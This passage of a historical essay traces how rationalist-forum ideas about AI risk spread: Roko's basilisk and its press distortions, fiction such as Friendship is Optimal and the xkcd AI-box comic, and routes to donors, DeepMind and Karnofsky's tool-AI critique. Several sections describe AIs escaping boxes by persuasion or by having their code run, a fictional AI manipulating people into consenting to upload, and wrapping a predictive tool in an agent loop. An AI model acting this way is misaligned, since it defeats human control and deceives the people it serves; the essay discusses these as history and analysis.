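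The ban also forced members to rely on one another's reputations. One member, who had not understood the post when it appeared and did not want to risk rereading it, tried to judge the danger from other people's opinions. This member knew of four people who thought the post too dangerous to discuss, including Yudkowsky and Roko, and five who did not, but trusted the judgement of the four more and sided with them. Another participant, who thought the danger very low and the quarrel more harmful, suggested that a poll would be better evidence. People could therefore support the ban without believing Roko's argument or even knowing what it was.

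Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and would rather never have heard of transhumanism. He put the probability involved at about one in 500.

### How many people believed it

At each stage of the story's spread, someone made a claim about how many LessWrong users took the basilisk seriously, usually with very little evidence.

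| Date | Source | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Roko | One person at the institute had nightmares | His word; the person was anonymous |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky | The post harmed "at least some readers" | His word |
| Late 2010 | RationalWiki | The site's leaders "really do believe" it | The deletions |
| June 2014 | MetaFilter | Some people suffered serious distress | RationalWiki's article |
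| July 2014 | Slate | "At least some" members believe all of it | Yudkowsky's reaction and Roko's regret |
| 2016 | Survey of LessWrong readers | 20.6 percent had felt some anxiety about it | 1,606 volunteers' answers |

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The passage mocked Yudkowsky and "the other great rationalist" for protecting everyone from an idea so horrible that knowing it made it more likely to come true. Other editors struggled to follow Roko's reasoning and thought he was trying to win support for the institute.

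Because LessWrong members could not discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki was the main public source on it for several years. Distressed LessWrong readers emailed its editors for help, and the editors eventually wrote a section to calm them down. These emails are good evidence that some people suffered, though the editors never gave a number. The editors later acknowledged that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the argument, and that Roko had partly meant to expose a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition.

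On 15 June 2014 a member of MetaFilter, a community site for sharing links, copied RationalWiki's sentences about distress into a post called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). One commenter had always assumed that LessWrong was a low-key forum about cognitive biases. Another wrote that its members were as rational as Scientologists are scientific. Several made the many-gods objection, and one of them said LessWrong's members sounded like "nuts" if they were changing their lives because of the basilisk. A more sympathetic reader said that judging LessWrong this way was like judging MetaFilter by its ugliest quarrel. Someone also confused the basilisk with Armstrong's story about the boxed AI, introducing the story with the phrase "in other words".

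A month later, on 17 July, Slate brought the story to a much larger audience with David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". A member of a wargaming forum reposted the article in full as *Roko's Basilisk*. Auerbach described the AI as "somewhat malevolent" and then as "evil". Roko had written about an AI that turned out well, and his objection to the institute's plans depended on that. In Auerbach's version, readers had to choose between helping an evil machine and suffering. He also told them they might already be living in the basilisk's simulation, an idea that came from Armstrong.

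Auerbach's quotations made Yudkowsky and Roko sound more frightened than their full comments did. He quoted Yudkowsky's insults and capitals but left out the advice to ignore all such blackmail. He quoted Roko's regret about the "potential self-harm" but stopped just before Roko said that the probability was small. He turned the one person with nightmares into "several LessWrong users" whom the idea had brought to the point of breakdown, and attributed this to Yudkowsky. He told readers that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it" without naming any. He was right, however, that Yudkowsky's reason for banning the subject was not a belief that the basilisk would exist.

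In August, Business Insider concluded that people should help the robots improve the world, or the robots would kill them for standing in the way. Roko had concluded the opposite. Retellings had exaggerated the nightmares well before then. In July 2012, an Observer article repeated a rumour that one reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong later stated that Yudkowsky himself had said "some readers" had breakdowns, but none of the three sources cited for this claim supported it. His 2010 notice about psychological damage comes closest, but it does not mention breakdowns.

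### Bensinger's correction and the critics

When LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tried to correct earlier retellings, most of which he thought had confused a conditional statement with an argument. Roko had claimed that if people built a certain kind of AI, it would punish those who had not donated. Someone who accepts this could conclude that everyone should donate or that nobody should build the AI, and Roko had concluded that nobody should build it. Bensinger noted that writers kept describing the basilisk as an argument used to raise money but never gave an example of anyone using it that way.

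He also wrote that other members had promptly rejected Roko's reasoning, and that journalists' only evidence to the contrary was Yudkowsky's moderation, which he blamed for much of the confusion. RationalWiki's editors give a different but compatible account, in which some commenters complained that just reading the post had made their own punishment more likely. Gwern, a prominent member, thought that only a few people on the site took the basilisk very seriously. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blogger wrote that it was basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts in general, and that it was unclear how seriously people had taken it.

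Critics replied that the episode was revealing even if few people believed the conclusion. RationalWiki's editors argued that LessWrong's core contributors had taught nearly all the premises.

The premises explain why the argument appeared on LessWrong. They don't show that members accepted it, because the same discussions of decision theory also produced the best reasons to ignore the threat. The episode is better evidence of Yudkowsky's authority. He could close a subject for five years, and at least one member supported him largely on trust. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread from November 2014 about a webcomic that mentioned the basilisk, one user was grateful for the affair because they had idealized Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree" and his mistake had made him seem human.

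The 2016 survey also gives critics some support. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 189 had felt anxious about it but said they worried about everything. But the question covered any past anxiety, which people can feel even about an argument they reject, and respondents had also had two years to read frightening press coverage. A few members still treated the argument as an open problem. The LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* defended a version of it, and a sceptic replied that the topic was "dreary" but might teach people something about whether acausal interaction is possible.

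### Religion, Musk and the Zizians

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who don't consider them religious. She examined the older religious arguments it drew on and the anxiety it caused on the forum. She argued that people who expect the Singularity to be a being with its own purposes are thinking religiously, and considered this significant in communities that looked down on religion and promised to perfect human reason.

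Singler's description fits the basilisk, an unseen judge who knows what people did and will punish them for it, although none of the three older meanings of "singularity" describes a being. The comparison works less well for Roko himself, who wanted to stop anyone from building the judge.

By 2018 the basilisk was also celebrity news. According to The Conversation's article on it, Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in the original post, thought of a pun on "Rococo" and looked it up online. He found that the musician Grimes had already used it in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood", which has a character called Rococo Basilisk. Musk contacted her, and that May they attended the Met Gala as a couple.

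In the article's version of the threat, the AI tortures people who "opposed or resisted its creation", whereas Roko's AI would have punished supporters who did not give enough. The article also defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information and reports that Yudkowsky considered the basilisk one, so readers could easily infer that he thought Roko was right.

Years later, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* used the basilisk against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger called the basilisk a "belief" that came from Yudkowsky's website. It did, but someone else had posted it there as an argument against Yudkowsky's plans, and Yudkowsky had deleted it.

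At least one person, Ziz LaSota, seems to have believed something similar. LaSota was the central figure in a small group that the press calls the Zizians, which news reports have linked to several killings in the United States. In 2025 The New York Times reported that she had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk and quoted her blog. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, every unfriendly AI would work together to torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

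LaSota feared bad AIs that would punish her for trying to save the world, whereas Roko had imagined a good one that punished people for doing too little to save it. Nobody could obey both threats, which illustrates the many-gods objection. LaSota's writing is good evidence that she was afraid, but it doesn't connect the basilisk to any of the deaths. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization from the same community, suggested a broader cause. She thought that people who expect AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody are already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

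## Fiction, games and comics

The press made Roko's basilisk widely known. Other ideas from the lists and forums reached outsiders through novels, games and comics, where most of them changed in a similar way to suit the plot.

A faithful story about a paperclip maximizer would be short, because the machine kills everyone and leaves no human characters to follow. *Universal Paperclips* avoids this problem by having the player act as the machine. A writer who wants human characters has to invent a reason for the machine to spare them, because the original argument doesn't include one.

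| Work | Author and first publication | What the AI wants | Why there are still people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion's Arm | M. Alan Kazlev, Anders Sandberg and others, online from 2000 | Many AIs with many aims | Some of the ruling AIs look after them |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Roger Williams, online in 2002 | To obey Asimov's Three Laws | The laws forbid it to let anyone die |
| *Eclipse Phase* | Posthuman Studios, 2009 | Unclear, after an alien virus infects it | The AIs disappear before finishing the job |
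| *Friendship is Optimal* | Iceman, on FIMFiction, 2012 | To satisfy human values through friendship and ponies | Its goal requires human minds |
| xkcd 1450 | Randall Munroe, 2014 | To stay in its box | It goes back in |

### Two early worlds

Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994, six years before SL4 existed. It stayed unpublished until 2002, when the technology site Kuro5hin hosted it for free. In the novel, a computer that obeys Asimov's laws discovers how to rewrite physical reality. Because the First Law forbids it to allow harm through inaction, the computer abolishes death and grants people almost anything they ask for. Caroline, who was old and dying when this happened, hates the result. She passes the time by arranging gruesome deaths for herself, and the computer revives her each time.

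Williams's machine does very nearly what the First Law requires and has enough power to do it everywhere, whereas Asimov's robots get caught between conflicting laws. This is closer to what worried the Singularity Institute when it campaigned against the Three Laws two years later. The machine also destroys alien civilizations in case they ever threaten humans, since the laws protect nobody else. The ending is more hopeful than the institute's argument, because Caroline and the machine's maker talk it into undoing what it has done, which is possible only if people can still argue with a superintelligence.

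Orion's Arm is the shared universe for which Kazlev defined "technorapture". He founded it in 2000 with Sandberg and two others, and volunteers have since written it as an online encyclopedia of a civilization about ten thousand years in the future. Its AIs have passed through a numbered series of singularities, rather than Vinge's single one, and minds at each level can't understand those at the next. The project conveys how far above us a mind might be, but its writers have to describe societies run by beings that are supposed to be impossible to describe. Vinge had complained of the same difficulty in 1983.

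### Eclipse Phase and the malicious machine

*Eclipse Phase*, a role-playing game released in August 2009, took much of its background from the same transhumanist circles. Players belong to a secret organization that protects humanity from existential risks. The game is set ten years after military AIs called TITANs improved themselves and killed most of the human race. Posthuman Studios published the books under a licence that let people copy and share them, so sales do not show how many people read them.

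On the game's forum, Byzantine Laser brought up the AI-box experiment, saying that it was relevant to the game and that nobody there had mentioned it. The discussion soon turned to whether a superintelligence would want to hurt anyone. Another poster, Saerain, found it "enormously improbable" that one would become malicious. Saerain could accept the TITANs only because the military had designed them, they had woken during a huge human conflict, and an alien virus had then taken them over.

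Sandberg answered that the danger was "destructive neglect", not malice. A superintelligence's makers could try to give it suitable goals, but he doubted they would reliably succeed, because people are bad at foreseeing the consequences of their own rules. His examples included legal loopholes, software vulnerabilities and ideologies that seemed good in theory but led to genocide. He advised players to think of such machines as "optimization processes rather than beings".

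The game's plot gave three special reasons for the TITANs' hostility, and at least one player concluded that a machine would need such reasons to be dangerous. But the game also brought that player to a forum where a researcher could correct the mistake.

Other players treated the box as an engineering problem. Decivre pointed out that therapists talk to prisoners all the time but never hold the keys to their cells. Sandberg replied that an AI might get out without anyone opening the box, if somebody ran a program it had written or built something on its advice. He also suggested, not very seriously, making the outside world so dangerous that an AI with any instinct for self-preservation would prefer to stay in.

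### Friendship is Optimal

The story that came closest to the technical argument was *Friendship is Optimal*, a piece of fan fiction based on *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a children's cartoon with a large adult following. A LessWrong member who writes as Iceman posted it on 14 November 2012 on FIMFiction, a site where fans of the cartoon published their own stories. In his LessWrong announcements, he thanked the members who helped to edit it. Bukal, who commented on the draft, advised him to try it on fans of the cartoon from outside LessWrong to find out which ideas needed more explanation.

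In *Friendship is Optimal*, as TV Tropes summarizes it, the toy company Hasbro commissions an official My Little Pony online game. Hanna, who runs the studio, builds an AI version of the cartoon's Princess Celestia, called CelestAI, to manage it. CelestAI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. She needs people's consent to upload their minds into the game, which destroys their bodies, so she persuades them to agree. As more people leave, civilization collapses around those who stay. She then takes apart the Earth and other planets to build more computers.

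According to the technical argument about misspecified goals, a powerful optimizer will sacrifice anything its goal leaves out for even a small gain in what the goal includes. CelestAI's goal leaves out much less than a paperclip maximizer's, because "values" covers whatever a person cares about, and CelestAI can work out what that is. The problems come from the three qualifications on the goal.

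The condition about ponies rules out every future without them. Suppose people's values are satisfied to 40 points out of 100 today, the best possible future would reach 100, and the best future with ponies would reach 90. CelestAI's world is then 50 points better than today, but permanently 10 points worse than the future Hanna could have had by leaving out a few words. Two readers who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the ending is happy, depending on which comparison they use.

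The consent condition protects people less than it seems to, because agreeing is final and CelestAI can ask again after a refusal. Suppose someone has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to be uploaded each time she asks. If the occasions are independent, the chance of refusing a hundred times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. CelestAI can also make people more likely to agree. According to TV Tropes, she gains enough influence over the outside world to arrange events so that almost anyone would consent, however reluctant they had been. This doesn't break the rule, which requires consent but doesn't restrict what she does to people's lives before she asks.

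The most harmful part of her goal is its restriction to human values. She treats intelligent aliens on the planets she consumes as raw material unless they fit her definition of a human. The uploaded humans may never notice, because they are enjoying themselves. Williams's machine had treated aliens in much the same way ten years earlier.

In *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, Gwern reports that readers split evenly between calling the story's world a utopia and calling it a particularly horrifying dystopia, though this is an impression rather than a count. Gwern considers the typical reaction to be that it "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". A commenter on the LessWrong post *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* was more positive and would choose that world over this one because it preserves so much of value, but added that this was different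 from calling it the best possible world.

A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, like the story, appeared on the forum of another science fiction setting, the Eldraeverse. Its writer disapproved of an AI that satisfies people's values without checking whether those values are ethical. But the writer also thought the story's humans had been "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky", because most of them survive in recognizable form, and other groups trying to build self-improving AI could easily have done worse.

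Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future would contain almost nothing of value unless its AI inherited human values in reliable detail. *Friendship Is Optimal* is consistent with that claim, because CelestAI does inherit them in detail. Before the story begins, Hanna solves most of the problem that Yudkowsky considered hardest, then adds a clause for her client. A reader who takes the story as a typical case of a misspecified goal will therefore underestimate how bad such cases could be.

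Even the story's attractions are open to dispute. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay that calls the story "quasi-utopian", considers how people would live alongside a machine that was better than them at everything. They might be lonely as well as inferior, since everyone else would prefer the machine's company. CelestAI solves this by designing a separate social circle for each uploaded person. Some readers consider this the kindest thing in the story, while others would find made-to-order friends unbearable. In the *2014 Survey Results*, "CelestAI" appears among the amusing answers to a question about religious denomination.

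### Harry Potter as a recruiter

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the most successful fiction from these communities, has very little to do with AI. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky published the first chapter on 28 February 2010 and finished the novel on 14 March 2015. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry treats magic as something to experiment on. He explains cognitive biases to his classmates, often in the terms Yudkowsky had used in the Sequences.

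In LessWrong's 2014 survey, about a quarter of the 1,503 respondents had found the site through the novel, a story about how to think. That was more than twenty times as many as had come through all other fiction combined (17 people, or 1.1 percent). About three-quarters of respondents had read at least part of the novel, including 897 who had read everything published so far. The survey did not cover people who learned something about AI from reading *Friendship is Optimal* or playing *Eclipse Phase* but never visited the site.

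The plot comes closest to AI risk near the end, when Harry's enemy forces him to take a magical vow not to destroy the world. The vow has to be worded so that keeping it can't itself cause the disaster, and it includes an exception that depends on a friend's honest agreement. Readers who knew the arguments about Friendly AI could recognize the problem, though others could enjoy the scene without learning that people had the same concern about computers.

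Newcomers came to LessWrong for the reasoning and found the AI arguments on the same site. Asked in a 2012 survey to describe LessWrong in 140 characters, one respondent wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter." People who came through the novel did about as well on four reasoning questions that year as those who came by other routes, answering 64 percent correctly against 66 percent. Those who had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias answered 74 percent correctly.

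### The AI that liked its box

On 21 November 2014 the popular webcomic xkcd published *AI-box experiment*. The character Cueball explains that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything, so nobody could keep it in a box if it could talk. Black Hat, a recurring troublemaker, opens the box. A glowing star floats out, says that it liked the box and asks to go back. When Black Hat refuses, the star repeats its demand in huge capitals and blinding light, and he gives in.

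explain xkcd's *1450*, a page on a fan wiki, points out that this reverses the original experiment, in which the AI had to persuade a person to release it. The joke also removes the persuasion. Black Hat needs no argument to open the box, and fans disagreed in the comments about whether the AI then persuaded him or just frightened him. One of them observed that the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, presumably couldn't write a superintelligent argument and had used special effects in its place. Yudkowsky had kept his own arguments secret for other reasons, so neither audience ever read the words that were supposed to be irresistible.

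Designers have seriously considered an AI that wants to stay in its box. The fan wiki refers readers to the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which discusses giving a question-answering machine such a motive. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread started the same day, one member realized that an AI might try to take over the universe so that it could stay in its box. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that an AI that manipulated outside events to prevent its own release was "not a very good Oracle design" because it would in effect be setting up a second AI outside to keep the first one in. Another member suggested that the AI's excursion in the comic was already part of such a plan.

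Most of the thread was about publicity. Munroe had added hover text to the comic about building an AI to torment everyone who "failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". One member was annoyed that many readers would first meet the AI box next to a much less important idea that Munroe encouraged them to mock. Others wanted to promote MIRI's mathematical problems to the extra visitors, or sell plush basilisks on MIRI's behalf. Yudkowsky posted a long Reddit comment attacking RationalWiki, which the comic hadn't mentioned. Moderators removed the comment for being antagonistic and later restored an edited version.

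At least one reader understood the comic's serious point. The next day, the blogger SelfAwarePatterns (2014) reposted it with the remark that "AIs won't want what we want." A year later, Munroe used the idea in another comic without explaining it. Language Log's *Take A Hint* (2015) reproduces that comic, whose hidden text is a fond recollection, dated 2060, of the sociable AI that used to talk its way out of a box.

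### Characters and motives

Stories can make the argument easier to understand by showing a machine making particular choices. CelestAI keeps her promise about consent and still gets her way with nearly everyone, which is much easier to picture than the statement that a condition may fail to restrain a powerful optimizer.

The objection to using fiction to explain AI risk is that characters need motives, while the argument for the risk was that machines might have no motives people would recognize. In 2007, Yudkowsky warned Overcoming Bias readers against reasoning from films such as *The Terminator*. A writer chooses every event in a story, so the story is not evidence of what would happen, but people who know this still start from stories when they try to imagine AI.

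In *Noosphere89's Shortform*, Noosphere89 makes a similar complaint about the community. He or she argues that people spread the idea that AI will destroy humanity because it makes a compelling story, with the highest possible stakes, good and evil sides, and superintelligence in the role of magic, and that much of the case for it rests on fiction by rationalists. The story's appeal is a plausible reason for people to pass the idea on, but the claim about fiction is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all made the main arguments before Yudkowsky started his novel. LessWrong's surveys also showed that the recruits from fiction did not turn it into a forum of people who feared AI above all else.

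Some ways of giving a machine a character weaken the argument less than others. The AI in xkcd likes its box, as a cat might. The TITANs are hostile because of a war and a virus. CelestAI is warm, patient and funny because that makes people more likely to agree to be uploaded, so her personality comes from her goal. Iceman's approach preserves the argument, but only for readers who notice that her charm is a means to that goal. TV Tropes reports that some readers had to be told the story was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment.

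## How the ideas reached donors, philosophers and AI companies by 2014

Fiction brought LessWrong new readers, but the forums' arguments reached people with money or academic posts mainly through essays, conferences and personal introductions. Someone who spoke at a Singularity Summit or subscribed to a mailing list may have ignored the ideas they met there, so the best evidence of influence is the person's own account of what changed their mind.

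### Two donors

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's best-known donor. In 2006 he offered to match $100,000 in donations from others, and he later helped pay for the Summits. His donations are well documented, but there is little evidence that he agreed with the institute. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel told the 2009 Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity coming too slowly, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had stopped wanting to hurry the Singularity years earlier.

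Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, noticed the same gap. The institute's supporters kept mentioning Thiel and Kurzweil to him as impressive backers. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, he replied that he had seen no public statement in which either man endorsed the institute's specific views. After watching both speak at Summits, he thought they disagreed with it. He suggested that they might give money to support the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology in general.

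Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has described how the forums influenced him. In 2009 a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new investors set him against the company and kept him from his daily work there. He told Edge that he looked for other important things to do and ended up reading Yudkowsky. The argument that caught his attention was that powerful AI would not necessarily turn out well by default, so people would have to work to make sure it did. He met Yudkowsky that year and began to donate.

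Two years later, Tallinn confirmed in an exchange with Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he says he considers this its most important contribution by far, and admits that he knows little about its research.

He told Edge that he repackaged the arguments in his own words and used his "street credibility" to get people to listen. He liked to ask listeners whether they had children, because parents who questioned whether humanity deserved to survive would also be questioning whether their own children did. He also asked whether they could program, because he had to explain AI to non-programmers with metaphors, which he considered imprecise.

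In May 2011 he told Karnofsky only that he put the probability of death from an AI disaster "in double digits", which could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent. In August he spoke to physicists and philosophers at a conference in Copenhagen. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post a physicist wrote the next day, reports that he was concerned that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out, and had "no doubt" people would create an AI in the near future. A reader could easily combine these two statements into a confident prediction of extinction.

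While sharing a taxi in Copenhagen, Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. The two men and the astronomer Martin Rees later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. Rees had not come to the subject through LessWrong. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. He was already worried about other ways technology might end civilization.

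Tallinn's second organization, the Future of Life Institute, began in the Boston area in 2014 under the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark also helped run the foundation that had organized the Copenhagen conference. The two men could have met that way, but this doesn't explain what persuaded Tegmark.

### DeepMind meets its investor

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. His opening slide showed the name DeepMind, which nobody had mentioned in public before. Hodson calls the lecture "an alibi", because Hassabis really wanted a minute with Thiel.

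Hassabis later gave The New York Times his own account, which Business Insider relayed. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he opened by saying that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million (£1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised).

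Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, whereas Hassabis says he spent a year preparing for the meeting. In both accounts, a conference run by people who feared a badly designed AGI helped start a company that set out to build AGI. But the talk was about neuroscience, and neither account suggests that Hassabis had taken his ideas from the forums.

Legg had closer links to them. He finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute. That year he also commented on one of Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias. In 2011, after co-founding DeepMind, he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

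However, he did not accept the institute's whole programme. When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can make a thing safe without understanding how it will work. He also feared that too much awareness could backfire if companies or governments secretly panicked and began an arms race.

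Tallinn invested in DeepMind too. *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists him as a former director. His fund joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Tallinn has corrected the occasional claim that he and Thiel funded it from the start.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson gives the early investors' return as 5,000 percent, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million. An anonymous source told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created. If the source is right, worry about AGI had by then become part of a commercial contract. Legg's fears may explain the clause, but so may Hassabis's wish to keep control of his company, since a second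 source said that all three founders sat on the board.

Google already had at least one employee who admired Yudkowsky. Tallinn described Moshe Looks to Karnofsky as Google's lead AGI developer and said Looks had urged AI developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

### Thirty-six interviews

Legg gave his answers to Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and had complained about the secrecy of the AI-box games. Kruel emailed experts from 2011 to 2013 to find out what they thought of the risks, going by the dates in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, who never replied. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered. Most worked on AI, but they also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

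He asked when machines would reach human level, how fast they might then improve themselves, how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, and whether the problem needed more money. The answers varied enormously.

| Respondent | Years by which human-level AI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance | Extinction caused by badly made AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2018, 2028, 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI |
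| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01 percent this century |
| Michael Littman, robot-learning researcher | 2050, 2062, 2112 | "Epsilon", a mathematician's word for a tiny amount |
| Hector Levesque, knowledge representation | No estimate | Low |
| David Plaisted, University of North Carolina | No estimate | Expected people to take precautions |
| Peter Bentley, University College London | Rejected the idea of a single human level | Likely only if the AI was too stupid and people relied on it too much |

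Legg's upper figure is 5,000 times Nilsson's. Yet Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, agreed with Yudkowsky about much else. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* he gave a 50 percent chance that a human-level machine would make itself vastly superhuman within days, and 90 percent within five years. He called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanted more work on safety. A commenter suggested that Nilsson's estimate of the danger was low because he had defined human level as the ability to do about 80 percent of human jobs, and a machine that does most jobs well need not try to take over the world.

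Others had less patience. Bentley found the discussion "a little silly" and said that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman complained that after every demonstration of a learning robot, somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He said the question stopped all useful discussion.

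LessWrong members criticized the questions almost as much as the answers. Some comments were harsh enough that one expert joked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." One member worried that the questions sounded so loaded that they would make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments. Others pointed out that "human-level intelligence" made experts think of robots from science fiction. In a later version, Kruel asked instead about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

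The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believed, since Kruel chose whom to ask and many did not reply. They are more useful for the reasons the researchers gave. Plaisted and Bentley thought AI was too far from such abilities to worry about, and Levesque thought other disasters were likelier. None of them argued in detail that a superintelligence would be safe, although Kruel had asked for their views on that subject.

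### Karnofsky and the tool

Karnofsky assumed in those years that such an argument existed. He had heard about Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit, where Hassabis was looking for Thiel.

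Karnofsky's 2012 critique on LessWrong made three main objections. The first was that even a careful attempt at Friendly AI would probably end in disaster. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent even if the institute finished its design, wrote a proof that the machine's goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check it. His reason was that the designers would be relying on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

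His second objection became the best known. In Karnofsky's terms, an agent program works out which action would most increase some quantity and takes it. A tool program does the same calculation but shows the user the best action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car or try to trick the driver into taking that route. Karnofsky's tool differed from a boxed AI because it wouldn't be trying to get out. He thought that nearly all software worked this way and that advanced AI could too. He also thought the institute made the world more dangerous by encouraging people to think about building agents.

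Karnofsky had already raised the idea with Tallinn in emails that followed their 2011 conversation. He described it as a two-line program that would predict the result of a hypothetical action and print the prediction. Tallinn answered that anyone could turn such a system into an agent by attaching a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it and acted on the answers. In his example, the queries were about what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be extremely dangerous, but he worried more that a person would use it to seize power, and he didn't see how research on Friendliness would help with that. Tallinn conceded that it probably wouldn't help much once such a system existed.

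Some LessWrong readers made Tallinn's point from experience. One, a system administrator, described writing programs that answered a question, learning to trust them, and then letting them act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did much the same with language models, which at first only answered questions and now carry out long tasks by themselves. Yudkowsky argued that the calculation inside a tool could itself go badly wrong, and that giving the program a safer-sounding name did not make the calculation much easier to get right. He did not claim that every advanced tool is secretly an agent.

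Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting are separate steps and that programmers can leave out the acting, but he underestimated how much people would want to add it back.

His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many particular assumptions, above all a sudden jump to superintelligence. He thought there was a better than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. If that estimate and his first one are independent, the chance that the distinction matters and that a Friendly AI built on it turns out well is below 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Even a half-percent chance would be worth a great deal if the alternative were extinction, so these figures alone aren't enough to decide whether to donate. Karnofsky's case against donating also depended on his argument that tools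 were a better approach and on his low opinion of the organization.

He thought its staff had few achievements to show for their supposedly superior rationality. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and generally agreed with the criticism of its past competence. Muehlhauser recalled in the comments that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

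Dario Amodei also took part in the 2011 conversation. He doubted whether the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to whatever happened. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that the actions people associated with defusing the bomb might be the most likely to set it off. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky now works there too, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

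### What "Superintelligence" took from the lists

Bostrom took part in the Extropians list and worked at Oxford, so he could take an argument from a mailing list to a university press. He had already done so in 2008, when *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-edited for Oxford University Press, included Yudkowsky's chapter with the smiley faces. *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about *Superintelligence*, credits him with more than 200 publications, and that record made him easier for many academics to take seriously than the lists were.

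Burden describes *Superintelligence* as the culmination of a period when Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the two most prominent writers on AI risk. Regular readers of the mailing lists would have recognized much of the book.

| Idea | Earlier version | Treatment in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good in 1965, then the "foom" debate of 2008 | Speed depends on the effort applied, divided by how hard the system is to improve; slow, moderate and fast takeoffs are separate cases |
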